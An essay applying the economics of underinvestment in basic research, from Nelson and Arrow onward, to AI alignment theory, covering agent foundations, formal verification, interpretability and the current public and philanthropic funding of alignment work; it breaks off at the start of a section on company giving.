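# The economics of basic research underinvestment applied to AI alignment theory

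## Basic research, public goods and the three kinds of alignment theory

Basic research is work done mainly to understand something, and its first users are other researchers. Since Richard Nelson's 1959 paper on the subject, economists have argued that private firms spend too little on it. Knowledge is costly to produce, cheap to copy and hard to keep from people who have not paid for it.

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people intend. Much of the work on it is experimental: researchers train a model, test it and change the training. Alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual part. It includes agent foundations (the study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealised agent), formal verification (machine-checked proof that a system satisfies a precise specification) and interpretability theory (the theory of how trained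 neural networks represent and compute things). Most of its results are theorems, definitions and small models, so the economists' argument should be relevant to it.

### Public goods, returns and spillovers

A public good is non-rival and non-excludable, a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces to Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave in the 1950s. Suppose that Bob pays for a streetlight outside his house. The light is non-rival because his neighbour Sally can walk home under it without leaving less light for Bob, whereas a grain of rice is rival because only one person can eat it. The light is non-excludable because Bob cannot stop Sally from benefitting. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's study of public support for computing, notes that the term "public good" does not imply that a government must supply the good.

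Suppose now that the light costs 150 and is worth 100 to each neighbour (the Stanford Encyclopedia uses these figures for a radio station). If Bob buys it alone, he spends 150 to get 100 and loses 50. That loss is his private return, meaning the net gain or loss to whoever paid. Bob and Sally together get 200 for 150, a gain of 50, which is the social return. Sally's 100 is a spillover, meaning a benefit or harm to someone other than the funder.

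A theorem has the same properties in purer form. In 1640 Pierre de Fermat stated that if p is a prime number, then aᵖ − a is divisible by p for every whole number a. (For p = 7 and a = 2 this gives 126, which is 18 × 7.) Any number of people can use this fact at once without using it up. Thomas Jefferson compared passing on an idea to lighting one candle from another, which leaves the first as bright as before. More than three centuries after Fermat, the inventors of the RSA encryption method built it on his result. They earned money from the method because they could patent it, and the American patent lasted until 2000, but nobody could patent the theorem, and Fermat earned nothing from this use of it.

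Using a theorem may take years of training, but the National Research Council observed that the knowledge remains non-rival despite this barrier, since any number of trained people can keep using it. Excludability depends on law and technology as well as on the nature of the good. For example, anyone with a receiver could once listen to a radio station, but digital broadcasters can exclude people who have not paid.

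The best-known example of the gap between social and private returns is hybrid corn. According to *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019), Zvi Griliches estimated in 1958 that the average dollar spent on hybrid corn research was yielding society 700 percent a year by 1955, and seed and corn producers kept almost none of it. Consumers received the gains through lower prices and higher output. Griliches warned that he had measured the return on a successful project and left out research that failed.

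*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) uses three decades of data on nearly 2,000 American firms to separate two kinds of spillover, the knowledge that reaches firms working on similar technology and the sales that an innovator takes from its rivals. If the lost sales were the larger effect, firms would be doing too much research, but the knowledge spillover was larger. The paper estimates that an extra dollar of research and development returns 58 percent to society and 14 percent to the firm. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen call this calculation rough, and it covers all research and development by listed, patenting companies, of which basic research is a small part. It shows a large gap between social and private returns but does not measure the gap for theoretical research.

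### Basic research and Pasteur's quadrant

Official statistics use the definitions in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). It defines basic research as experimental or theoretical work to acquire new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim, and experimental development draws on both to make or improve products. According to the manual, researchers usually publish the results of basic research or circulate them to colleagues, and seldom sell them.

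Alignment theory fits this definition awkwardly, because the people who work on it have an urgent use in view. The manual's subcategory of "oriented basic research" suits it better. This is research done in the expectation that it will supply a broad base of knowledge for solving recognised or expected problems. The political scientist Donald Stokes went further and argued that it is a mistake to place research on a single scale from basic to applied.

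The scale owes much to Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science. His 1945 report to the president described basic research as work done without thought of practical ends, and as the source of later technology. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, asked where Louis Pasteur belongs on this scale. Pasteur founded microbiology while working on anthrax in sheep, rabies in people and spoilage in milk and wine, so he belongs at both ends. Stokes therefore replaced the scale with two questions: does the researcher seek fundamental understanding, and does the researcher have a use in mind? Niels Bohr sought only understanding when he worked out the structure of the atom. Thomas Edison sought only use, and may have missed discovering the electron because he noted a current effect in a heated filament and moved on. Pasteur sought both, a combination Stokes called *Pasteur's Quadrant* in his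 1997 book of that name.

Nelson came to much the same view. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he admitted that in 1959 he had still partly believed that basic researchers have little interest in applications. He now placed computer science in Pasteur's quadrant. He also cited two surveys of industrial research managers, and most of the academic fields they said had helped them most were in the same quadrant.

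Judged by researchers' motives, as Stokes classified research, nearly all alignment theory then belongs in Pasteur's quadrant. But his classification doesn't cover how far a result is from working in a product, and the three strands differ a good deal in that distance.

### Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations ask what it would mean for any agent, whether a person, a program or something not yet built, to hold sound beliefs, pursue goals, decide well and accept correction. A good example of their work is *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), whose five authors all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California.

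They started from a gap in probability theory. Ordinary probability deals with facts that one has to observe, such as how a coin fell, but a reasoner could work out the 87,653rd digit of π by thinking for long enough. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "it is a 7" follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as any mathematical truth does, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement that implies it. A perfectly rational reasoner would therefore have to be certain of the digit before calculating it, a requirement that doesn't help a reasoner with limited time.

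Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. A slow process produces proofs that show which shares pay. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who uses a reasonably fast method (one that runs in polynomial time) and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits at those prices.

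Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for ever larger n. A trader could sell one share on each digit, collecting 30 cents and paying out a dollar about one time in ten. The trader would gain an average of 20 cents a share, without end. A logical inductor's price must therefore settle near 10 cents, assuming that no fast method predicts the digits. "Logical Induction" proves that a computable algorithm meets the condition, and that many other desirable properties follow from it, including accurate beliefs about the reasoner's own current beliefs.

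The algorithm is nowhere near use in a deployed model. Its inventors called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing resources, most of its guarantees hold only in the long run with poor bounds on how long that is, and it has no means of choosing what to think about. But it offers other theorists a standard of good reasoning under limited time.

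Some in the field think this remoteness is inherent in the subject. Altair (2025) wrote in *Agent foundations* that he runs no experiments and cannot think of any that would help. Powerful agents do not yet exist, and in his view present models do not show the behaviour he wants to understand. He compared the work to Alan Turing's theory of computation, which came before the computers it described. A reader replied that people and current AI models are both agents to some degree, and that if a theory does not apply to either, there is no reason to trust it about anything stronger. The reader added that computation may be an unusually tidy subject, which would make its success a poor guide. This second point seems more serious, because nobody yet knows whether agency has a neat mathematical core, and the example of a field that turned out to have one cannot settle the question.

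### Formal verification

Formal verification aims to show that a program behaves correctly on all possible inputs, whereas testing tries only some of them. Practitioners state in a logical language what the program must do, describe in the same language what each instruction does, and then prove from these descriptions that the program meets its requirements. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof.

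Writing the specification is harder than it sounds. For a program that sorts a list, requiring the output to be in order is not enough, because a program that always returned an empty list would pass. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input.

Engineers have done this for substantial programs. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France built CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor), with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves what the source code does. In 2011 a group at the University of Utah tested a range of compilers on huge numbers of random programs and found faults in all of them, but CompCert's faults were only in parts that the proof did not cover. Another group used public money to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

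The same technique has much more limited use in AI. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 artificial neurons, and showed that the difficulty of such proofs can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. A large language model has millions of neurons. A bigger obstacle may be stating the property to prove, because no one has a formula for "do not deceive the user", while a rule like "never advise a left turn when the other aircraft is here" can be written mathematically.

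Provable guarantees are still attractive. Two advisers to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute runs with partners, single them out in their statements of support. Andrea Lincoln of Boston University does so because a solution must withstand optimisation pressure, and Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley does so because attackers will target AI systems.

### Interpretability theory

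A neural network holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. Interpretability theorists ask what those numbers stand for, how the network combines them, and what would count as an explanation of the network. Many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, contrary to the simplest hope, which was that each would stand for one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, gives a mathematical account of why this happens.

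Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a set of quantities, which they called features, into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. For example, two features x and y that are never negative can be stored in a single number, h = x − y. A positive h is read as x = h, and a negative h as y = −h. This recovers the features perfectly if only one is present, but produces an error if both are. Suppose each feature appears independently on one input in ten. Sharing h then causes an error on one input in a hundred, whereas reserving h for x would lose y on one input in ten. Sharing therefore works better for rare features. The trained networks learned such arrangements on their own, sometimes in regular geometric patterns. With two dimensions, for instance, they placed five rare features at the corners of a regular pentagon.

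This theory soon found a practical use. In 2024 Anthropic applied a method based on the same idea to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was then selling. The method trains a second network to separate the overlapping features. Anthropic's researchers extracted millions of candidate features, and when they amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. In the toy networks, the researchers could check the results because they had chosen the features themselves. But nobody has an independent list of a real model's true features, so the method is useful for investigating models but falls well short of a guarantee.

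### How near each strand is to a product

Interpretability theory and formal verification are closer to products than agent foundations is, mainly because the things they study already exist. A theorist with an idea about features can test it on a working model the same week, and a mistake in a program being verified shows up as a failed proof. Altair made the same distinction, writing that other parts of AI safety can usefully experiment on existing models because they ask different questions. Verification also has paying customers outside AI, including aircraft and processor makers, who bear the cost when a design is wrong.

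Agent foundations is at the basic end of the scale from basic to applied research. Most interpretability theory is oriented basic research, with applied work following close behind. Verification is largely applied when the target is ordinary software, but a project to prove that a language model is honest would be at the basic end, like agent foundations, because someone would first have to work out what the specification means.

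Universities, non-profit institutes and AI companies employ most of the researchers in these fields. Agent foundations relies more on small non-profits and on people with no institution. *My research agenda in agent foundations*, for example, was written by someone who has worked independently since 2022.

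## Why markets underfund basic research: the argument of Nelson and Arrow

Whoever funds a theorem gets little of its value to others. Richard Nelson built a theory of research spending on this observation in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Kenneth Arrow generalized it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Both were working with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. Albuquerque (2008) notes in *Apresentação*, his introduction to a Brazilian reprint of Nelson's paper, that Adam Smith and Karl Marx had already discussed the economic role of science, but he credits Nelson and Arrow with opening a new stage in the subject.

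According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), federal research funding generally averaged less than half a percent of American GDP in the 1950s and rose above 2 percent in the early 1960s, during the space race with the Soviet Union.

### Nelson on results that nobody can predict

Nelson began with the rule that a society should spend on basic research up to the point where the research's social value exceeds its social cost by the most. The social value is the total benefit that people get from the research over the years, with later benefits counting for less. The social cost is what the same people and equipment would otherwise have produced. A firm makes a similar calculation but counts only its own income. If it could foresee an invention and collect everything that the invention was worth to other people, it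 would spend the amount that was best for society, so Nelson saw no shortfall in applied research of that kind.

He then argued that a firm may see a large market for a product and still be right not to develop it, because with existing knowledge it would have to try too many designs that don't work. New scientific knowledge lowers the expected cost by letting the inventor skip such designs. When the missing knowledge is cheap to find and the firm knows what to look for, it can run an applied project to find it.

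Basic research seldom gives a firm that option. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera. Pasteur accidentally infected some chickens with a weak strain, and they fell ill and recovered. When he later gave the same birds a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed healthy. Pasteur changed the direction of his research to find out why, which led to vaccines made from weakened microbes. Nelson thought loose goals made sense when outcomes were so uncertain, because a researcher who can follow a surprise gets more out of each dollar. But a sponsor who allows this cannot know which industry the result will help.

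A firm that makes a wider range of products is therefore more likely to be able to use a given finding. Suppose a finding in chemistry is equally likely to be useful in any one of twenty industries. A company that only makes paint has a 1 in 20 chance of being able to use it, while a company active in eight of the industries has an 8 in 20 chance. Nelson's real example was the chemical company Du Pont, where Wallace Carothers began studying long-chain molecules with no practical aim. Du Pont expected almost any breakthrough in this new field to be valuable to it, and the research led to nylon. Nelson concluded that only firms with a broad range of products can expect to use what they find in basic research. A huge company with a single kind of product would have no better chance than the paint maker.

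French firms behave much as Nelson expected. Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019), in *Back to Basics*, matched a government survey of research spending with data on the industries in which each firm and its affiliates operated. They found that firms in more industries spent a larger share of their research money on basic research.

Nelson gave two further reasons for a shortfall. A project can take many years to produce any income, which deters firms that worry about surviving until then. Firms also dislike risk, and a firm too small to spread its money over many projects will value each one at less than it is worth to society, even if the firm captures all the benefits.

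Nelson saw a contradiction in leaving basic research to business. Research goes best when everyone can see the results, but a firm in a competitive industry profits from a result only by keeping it from its rivals. If governments wanted business to do more basic research, he argued, they would have to accept large, diversified firms with near-monopolies in several markets. The alternative was a deliberate public policy. He preferred that universities do the work because academics have reasons to publish quickly, and he worried that defence contracts were drawing them away from basic research.

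### Arrow's three causes

Arrow started from the well-known result that, under certain conditions, competitive markets allocate resources efficiently, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. He showed that research breaks these conditions in three ways, which he called uncertainty, indivisibility and inappropriability.

Research is inherently uncertain because nobody can know in advance what it will reveal. This risk would do no harm if people could insure against everything. A farmer could sell wheat that he would deliver only if the rains were good, and other people could bet on the weather, until each risk ended up with someone willing to bear it. Real markets offer only some of this insurance, partly because insurance changes behaviour, a problem Arrow called the moral factor and economists now call moral hazard. A man who could insure his house for twice its value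 would have a reason to burn it down, and a laboratory insured against failure would have less reason to succeed. Large companies can reduce the problem by running many small projects at once, so that the successes offset the failures, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

Indivisibility follows from the non-rivalry of knowledge, because a lemma costs the same to prove however many people use it. Suppose that one costs $1 million and that fifty laboratories could use it. Ten of them would gain $200,000 each and the other forty would gain $10,000 each. An owner who charges $200,000 collects $2 million and makes a profit, but forty laboratories go without the lemma. An owner who charges $10,000 reaches all fifty but collects only $500,000, which doesn't cover the cost. The efficient price is zero because sharing the lemma costs nothing, but no business would prove it at that price.

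Arrow's third cause is close to what economists now call non-excludability. His example was the discovery that a certain metal resists high heat. In principle, everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance should pay the discoverer. So should a chemist who hears of the discovery and tests related metals, and so should everyone who benefits from what the chemist finds. No patent office could track all these debts. Information also leaks when a firm uses it in a product and when staff change employers.

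Even a secret idea is hard to sell. Suppose Sally, an independent theorist, has worked out why a popular interpretability method sometimes gives wrong answers, and offers to tell an AI company for $1 million. The company cannot judge whether the explanation is worth that much until it hears it, and by then it has no reason to pay. Arrow noted that strong property rights would remove the problem, because the company could look first and pay before using the idea. Without them, the company may offer what such tips have been worth on average. If that is $20,000, Sally will keep her explanation to herself, and the company will hear mainly from people whose ideas are worth less than that.

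These problems are worse for basic research. Its output is useful only as an input to other research, and Arrow thought an owner would find it much harder to charge for that use than for use in making a product. Buyers are also more likely to undervalue it, because they have to guess what it might lead to. For example, the first users of a logical inductor, the standard of good reasoning described earlier, are other theorists. They could not say what it will be worth to them, and most have no money to pay for it.

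Secrecy would let the firm keep more of the value, but it would slow down everyone else's research. Arrow argued that researchers starting on a subject cannot tell which lines of work are promising, so it is better to try many and drop the poor ones as evidence comes in. This works well only if each group knows what the others have found. He concluded that private firms would underinvest in research generally and that the shortfall "will be greater for more basic research".

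### The firm's test

A simple formula brings these arguments together. A firm that cares only about expected profit should pay for a project if

s × p × V ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ ≥ C

Here C is the cost today, p is the chance of success, V is what a success would be worth to everyone combined, s is the share of V that the firm can capture, and T is the number of years before that value arrives. The discount rate r is how much less a dollar counts for each year it is delayed. At 10 percent, $110 next year counts the same as $100 now. Society's test is the same except that s is 100 percent and r is usually lower.

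Suppose a project costs $5 million and has a 10 percent chance of producing something worth $400 million in eight years. A firm that funds it would capture 10 percent of the value and discounts at 10 percent a year, while society discounts at 3 percent. The firm's expected income is 0.1 × 0.1 × $400 million, or $4 million, which discounting over eight years reduces to about $1.9 million, so the firm should turn the project down. For society, the expected value is $40 million, which discounting reduces to about $31.6 million, more than six times the cost.

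The firm differs from society in two ways, and the table changes them one at a time.

| | Share counted | Discount rate | Expected value today | Worth $5m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 100% | 3% | $31.6m | Yes |
| Firm's discount rate only | 100% | 10% | $18.7m | Yes |
| Firm's share only | 10% | 3% | $3.2m | No |
| Firm | 10% | 10% | $1.9m | No |

The firm would refuse the project even if the value arrived immediately, because it would capture so little of that value that it would still expect only $4 million. Its discount rate alone would not stop the project, since at that rate the firm would go ahead if it could capture about 27 percent of the value. Patents, secrecy and a head start over rivals all raise the captured share, and some firms do basic research for other reasons, such as being able to understand what outsiders discover.

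The 10 percent chance of success lowers the expected returns to the firm and to society in the same proportion, so it doesn't account for the difference between them. It does matter if the firm is afraid of a 90 percent chance of losing its money. A large company can reduce that risk by paying for twenty such projects, which gives it an 88 percent chance of at least one success if the projects succeed or fail independently. But the projects would still be unprofitable, because the company would spend $100 million and could expect to get back about $37 million.

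*R&D is a Huge Externality, So Why Do Markets Do So Much*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to doubt that firms are especially impatient. An owner close to retirement still cares about a company's distant future, because the price a buyer will pay depends on it. Politicians have no such stake to sell. This is a fair objection to blaming the shortfall on short-sighted business, but the table shows that the case for a shortfall does not depend on impatience. A buyer will pay only for the future income that the company can capture, and may also struggle to value unfinished research, for the reason Arrow gave.

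The formula also helps to explain Nelson's claim that if private laboratories do any basic research, society should spend more on it. A firm keeps adding projects until the value it captures from the last one only just covers the cost. If the firm captures less than the full value, that last project is worth more to society than it cost, and so another one like it would be too. Nelson admitted that the argument was not airtight, since it treats research in company and university laboratories as the same good and assumes that universities can do it at least as cheaply.

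### Whether a monopoly would do better

If the main problem is that firms capture too little of the benefit, one remedy might be a firm so dominant that it serves most of the people who benefit. Nelson thought monopolists might be better able than competitive firms to hold on to knowledge until it had a use. Arrow was less hopeful, because a monopolist already earns good profits without the invention, so it gains less from inventing.

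Suppose a product costs $60 to make, buyers want 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and an invention lowers the cost to $50. If many firms compete, the price before the invention is $60 and they sell 40 units. An outside inventor with a secure patent can charge them a royalty of $10 on each unit and earn $400. Before the invention, a monopolist would sell 20 units at $80, for a profit of $400. With the invention, its best price is $75, at which it sells 25 units and makes $625, so the invention is worth only $225 to it. The outside inventor therefore has a stronger incentive to invent than the monopolist, but still earns less than the $450 buyers would gain if the price fell from $60 to the new cost of $50.

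The gap grows with the importance of the invention. If the cost fell to $10, the outside inventor would earn $2,025 and buyers could ideally gain $3,250, so the inventor's share of the ideal gain would drop from 89 to 62 percent. Arrow tentatively suggested that markets are biased against major inventions. He assumed that the inventor has perfect property rights, so this bias adds to the problem of leaks. He also allowed that a monopolist might lose less to imitators, which would strengthen its incentive to invent. A few very large AI companies might therefore keep more of the value of alignment theory than many small ones would, but Arrow's reasoning doesn't show that they would spend more on it.

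### Measured gaps

Economists have since tried to measure the difference between private and social returns. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen did so in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), using data on American firms from 1981 to 2001. As in the later study by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, they separated the ideas a firm gives to others from the customers it takes from them. They used firms' patent fields to see which worked on similar technology, and their sales by industry to see which were rivals. IBM, for instance, patented in similar fields to both Intel and Apple, but only Apple was a close rival in sales.

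Another difficulty is that when a field is booming, its firms tend to spend more on research and do well, which can look like a spillover when none exists. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen therefore looked at changes in research spending that came from federal and state tax breaks. They estimated a social return of 55 percent and a private return of 21 percent, close to the 58 and 14 percent that Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen later found with more recent data. Small firms had lower social returns because they tended to work in technical niches where few others could use their ideas.

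Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers took a much simpler approach in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). They imagined that a country stopped all research for one year and lost that year's growth in income per person. Income would stay lower by that amount in every later year. If growth is 1.8 percent a year and the discount rate is 5 percent, the permanent loss is worth 1.8 ÷ 5, or 36 percent of a year's income. Research costs about 2.7 percent of a year's income, so each dollar returns about $13. This calculation includes both lost customers and borrowed ideas without measuring either. But $13 is an average over all research, and the return on the next dollar may be lower. Jones and Summers also attributed all growth to research. When they allowed for delays and the cost of new equipment, among other things, they still found it hard to get the return below $4 per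 dollar.

Both studies cover research of every kind, but Akcigit and colleagues separate basic from applied research. They built a mathematical model of an economy in which basic research can help many industries and applied research helps only one, and fitted it to French data for 2000 to 2006, with 13,708 yearly observations of firms. They used Nelson's idea to measure the spillovers. If basic research often pays off in unexpected industries, firms active in more industries should do more of it, and the researchers can estimate the size of those payoffs from how much more these firms do.

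They estimated that firms ignore 68 percent of the benefits that their basic research brings to other industries. The resulting loss was about as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 4.6 percent. To their surprise, the best possible economy in their model spent only slightly more on research in total but moved money from applied to basic research. Firms were doing too much applied research, partly because basic research makes it more profitable. A tax credit for all research therefore does little good, because it also pays firms to do more applied research. The best policy they found was a subsidy of 49 percent for basic research and 11 percent for applied research. Firms would have a reason to relabel applied work as basic, but the policy still helped as long as they mislabelled less than about half of it.

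These figures come from the July 2019 manuscript. In the version published in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2021, Akcigit and colleagues keep the main conclusion and again warn that uniform subsidies can make the imbalance worse. The precise numbers deserve caution because they depend on the model. When Akcigit and colleagues removed basic research from the model and refitted it, the best policy was to discourage research.

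The evidence on spillovers is also narrower than the precise estimates suggest. Mohamad Adhami, an economist at Stanford, quotes a 2021 review in which Kevin Bryan and Heidi Williams call the evidence on their size "quite thin". He adds that most of it relies on patents and so misses inventions that nobody patented, such as the polio vaccine. Such evidence would also miss most alignment theory, since theorists usually publish their results and seldom patent them. The studies support the claim that firms neglect a large part of the value of their research, but none of them measures how large that part is for a theorem about AI.

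### Objections

Harold Demsetz criticised Arrow in *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint* (1969) for comparing real markets with an ideal allocation, which Demsetz called the "nirvana approach". Any real arrangement will look bad next to an ideal, so he argued for comparing real markets with real governments. He applied the same reasoning to risk. Insurance against failed research would make researchers careless, and Demsetz regarded that carelessness as a real cost. A market that declines to offer such insurance may be avoiding that cost, in which case it has not failed.

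Arrow had conceded part of this. He wrote that a public funder would find it hard to decide how much to spend and how to prevent waste. Charles Hitch, a colleague at RAND, gave an example in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies that wanted an Army Air Corps contract built prototypes with their own money, and the losers did not get that money back. By the time Hitch wrote, the Air Force chose between drawings and paid the development costs. Companies made optimistic promises about performance, the Air Force tended to pick the most optimistic, and long delays sometimes followed.

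Demsetz was right about the comparison, but a government doesn't have to be very good to come out ahead when the captured share is small. In the worked example, a public funder whose poor judgement cut its projects' chance of success from 10 percent to 2 percent would still expect about $6.3 million of value for each $5 million spent, before counting the harm done by raising the taxes. The margin is that wide only because the example assumes that a success is worth $400 million. For hybrid corn, economists could check such an assumption against the record, and Arrow suggested raising or lowering research budgets according to past returns. Agent foundations has no such record, so Demsetz's objection has more force there.

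Terence Kealey went further, arguing in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) that science would do better without government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes his reading of history as wide but selective. The National Research Council accepted that economists had raised serious theoretical objections to public funding, but judged that the evidence supported the general presumption that markets alone spend too little.

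Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980) that competing firms can instead spend too much on research in total, because they duplicate one another's work. Suppose the first firm to develop a product will earn $100 million, each firm must spend $10 million to compete, and any one of them would certainly succeed alone. Entering is worthwhile until ten firms have joined, each with a one-in-ten chance of being first. Together they spend $100 million on a product that one firm could have developed for $10 million.

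Races like this happen when firms expect a large private reward, which they seldom do from basic research. Some of the apparent duplication is also useful, because when nobody knows which approach will work, ten laboratories trying different ones are worth more than one laboratory. Arrow made this argument for variety in the early stages of a subject. The objection is strongest for research close to a product, where the French results support it by showing too much applied research alongside too little basic research. If AI companies resemble those firms, they could be racing to improve products while neglecting theory, although nobody has estimated this for AI.

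The last objection came from Nelson himself. In 2006 he still agreed with most of what he had written, but he thought that he and Arrow had relied too much on the idea of "market failure". Economists who use it treat the market as the normal arrangement and universities as a repair. Nelson objected that one institution's flaws do not explain why another exists or how it works. To understand academic research, he argued, one has to study directly the history of universities and the ways scientists judge and build on one another's work.

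He also thought both papers relied too readily on probabilities. They treated uncertainty as though a decision-maker could list the possible outcomes and assign each a probability. In many of the cases economists later studied, the people involved had not imagined what eventually happened.

This second criticism applies to the firm's test, because nobody can reliably estimate p or V for most basic research. Fermat could not have estimated what his work would be worth to encryption. But a firm that cannot estimate a project's value has even less reason to pay for it, so the criticism weakens the calculation more than the conclusion that firms will spend too little. Public funders cannot use the formula to choose projects either, and have to rely on the judgement of people who know the field.

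## Who pays for alignment theory now, and whether outside money displaces company money

Nelson and Arrow's argument predicts that AI companies will leave most alignment theory to governments and philanthropists. Current spending fits this prediction, but only loosely, because the large funders do not report spending on theory separately from other AI safety work.

Total company spending on research doesn't show how much companies spend on basic work such as alignment theory. Tabarrok puts private research spending in the United States at $463 billion a year and public spending at $138 billion. A reader replied that much corporate research goes into things like adding another blade to a razor.

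### The Alignment Project

The clearest public figures come from Britain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. In the government's press release, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". By February 2026 new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had brought the fund to £27 million, or about $36 million. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

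According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty applicants, about one in thirteen, won grants of £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000.

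AISI described three of the winners, and they show how hard it is to say what counts as theory. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are clearly doing theory, using the economics of incentives and information to study how an AI system adapts to its users and what it should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford combine theory and experiment in their work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can easily predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which should make the outcome easier to predict, and the researchers will test it at a meaningful scale. The third winner, a non-profit called LawZero, is designing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and most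 of that looks like engineering. One or two of the three projects are therefore theory, depending on how one counts the Stanford project.

Ministers promised a second round for the summer of 2026 in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and in March AISI was still telling applicants to expect one. By August, AISI had written on *The Alignment Project* website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. No second round appears to have opened since.

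AISI gave no reason there, but Irving and others from the team that ran the first round left to found Resolution, a non-profit in Berkeley. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to combine theory with experiments.

### Philanthropic money

Resolution soon had more money than the whole Alignment Project. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes a grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant.

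Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It called the Resolution grant its largest for AI safety. It also gave an initial $10 million to the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

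These totals include much besides theory. The same funder recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a laboratory known mainly for experiments, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. One rough estimate of how its grants used to divide comes from Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, a machine-made summary of someone else's analysis. It puts recorded technical safety grants in 2024 at $28 million, with 68 percent going to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models do. That would leave about $9 million for everything else, including theory. The estimate deserves caution because it covers a much smaller pool than the $168 million.

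The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers the other philanthropic funders. Its figures add up to about $550 million for all AI safety work in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, though many are guesses and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. Part of the expected increase would come from the AI industry's own wealth. The bulletin's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, rises from nothing in 2025 to $250 million in 2026.

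### Government science budgets

The United States has no equivalent of the Alignment Project, although the White House called for similar funding a week before the British launch, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. The US government's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

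Much of the mathematics and computer science behind alignment theory has depended on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science. Its budget was about $8.8 billion in both 2025 and 2026. The president requested $4.0 billion for 2027, though Congress makes the final decision (Liu 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). In July 2026 the government also pledged $5 billion for AI in science, but that money is meant to help scientists use AI, not to explain how AI works. At the hearing where the president's science adviser announced the pledge, lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

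The NSF spends very little of its budget on alignment. Its most relevant programme was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million partnership with Open Philanthropy announced in 2023. It paid for foundational research on learning systems that engineers could be highly confident were safe. Another NSF programme, Formal Methods in the Field, pays verification researchers to work with people in other areas of computing. In Britain, the research agency ARIA funds verification through its Safeguarded AI programme.

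### What the companies give

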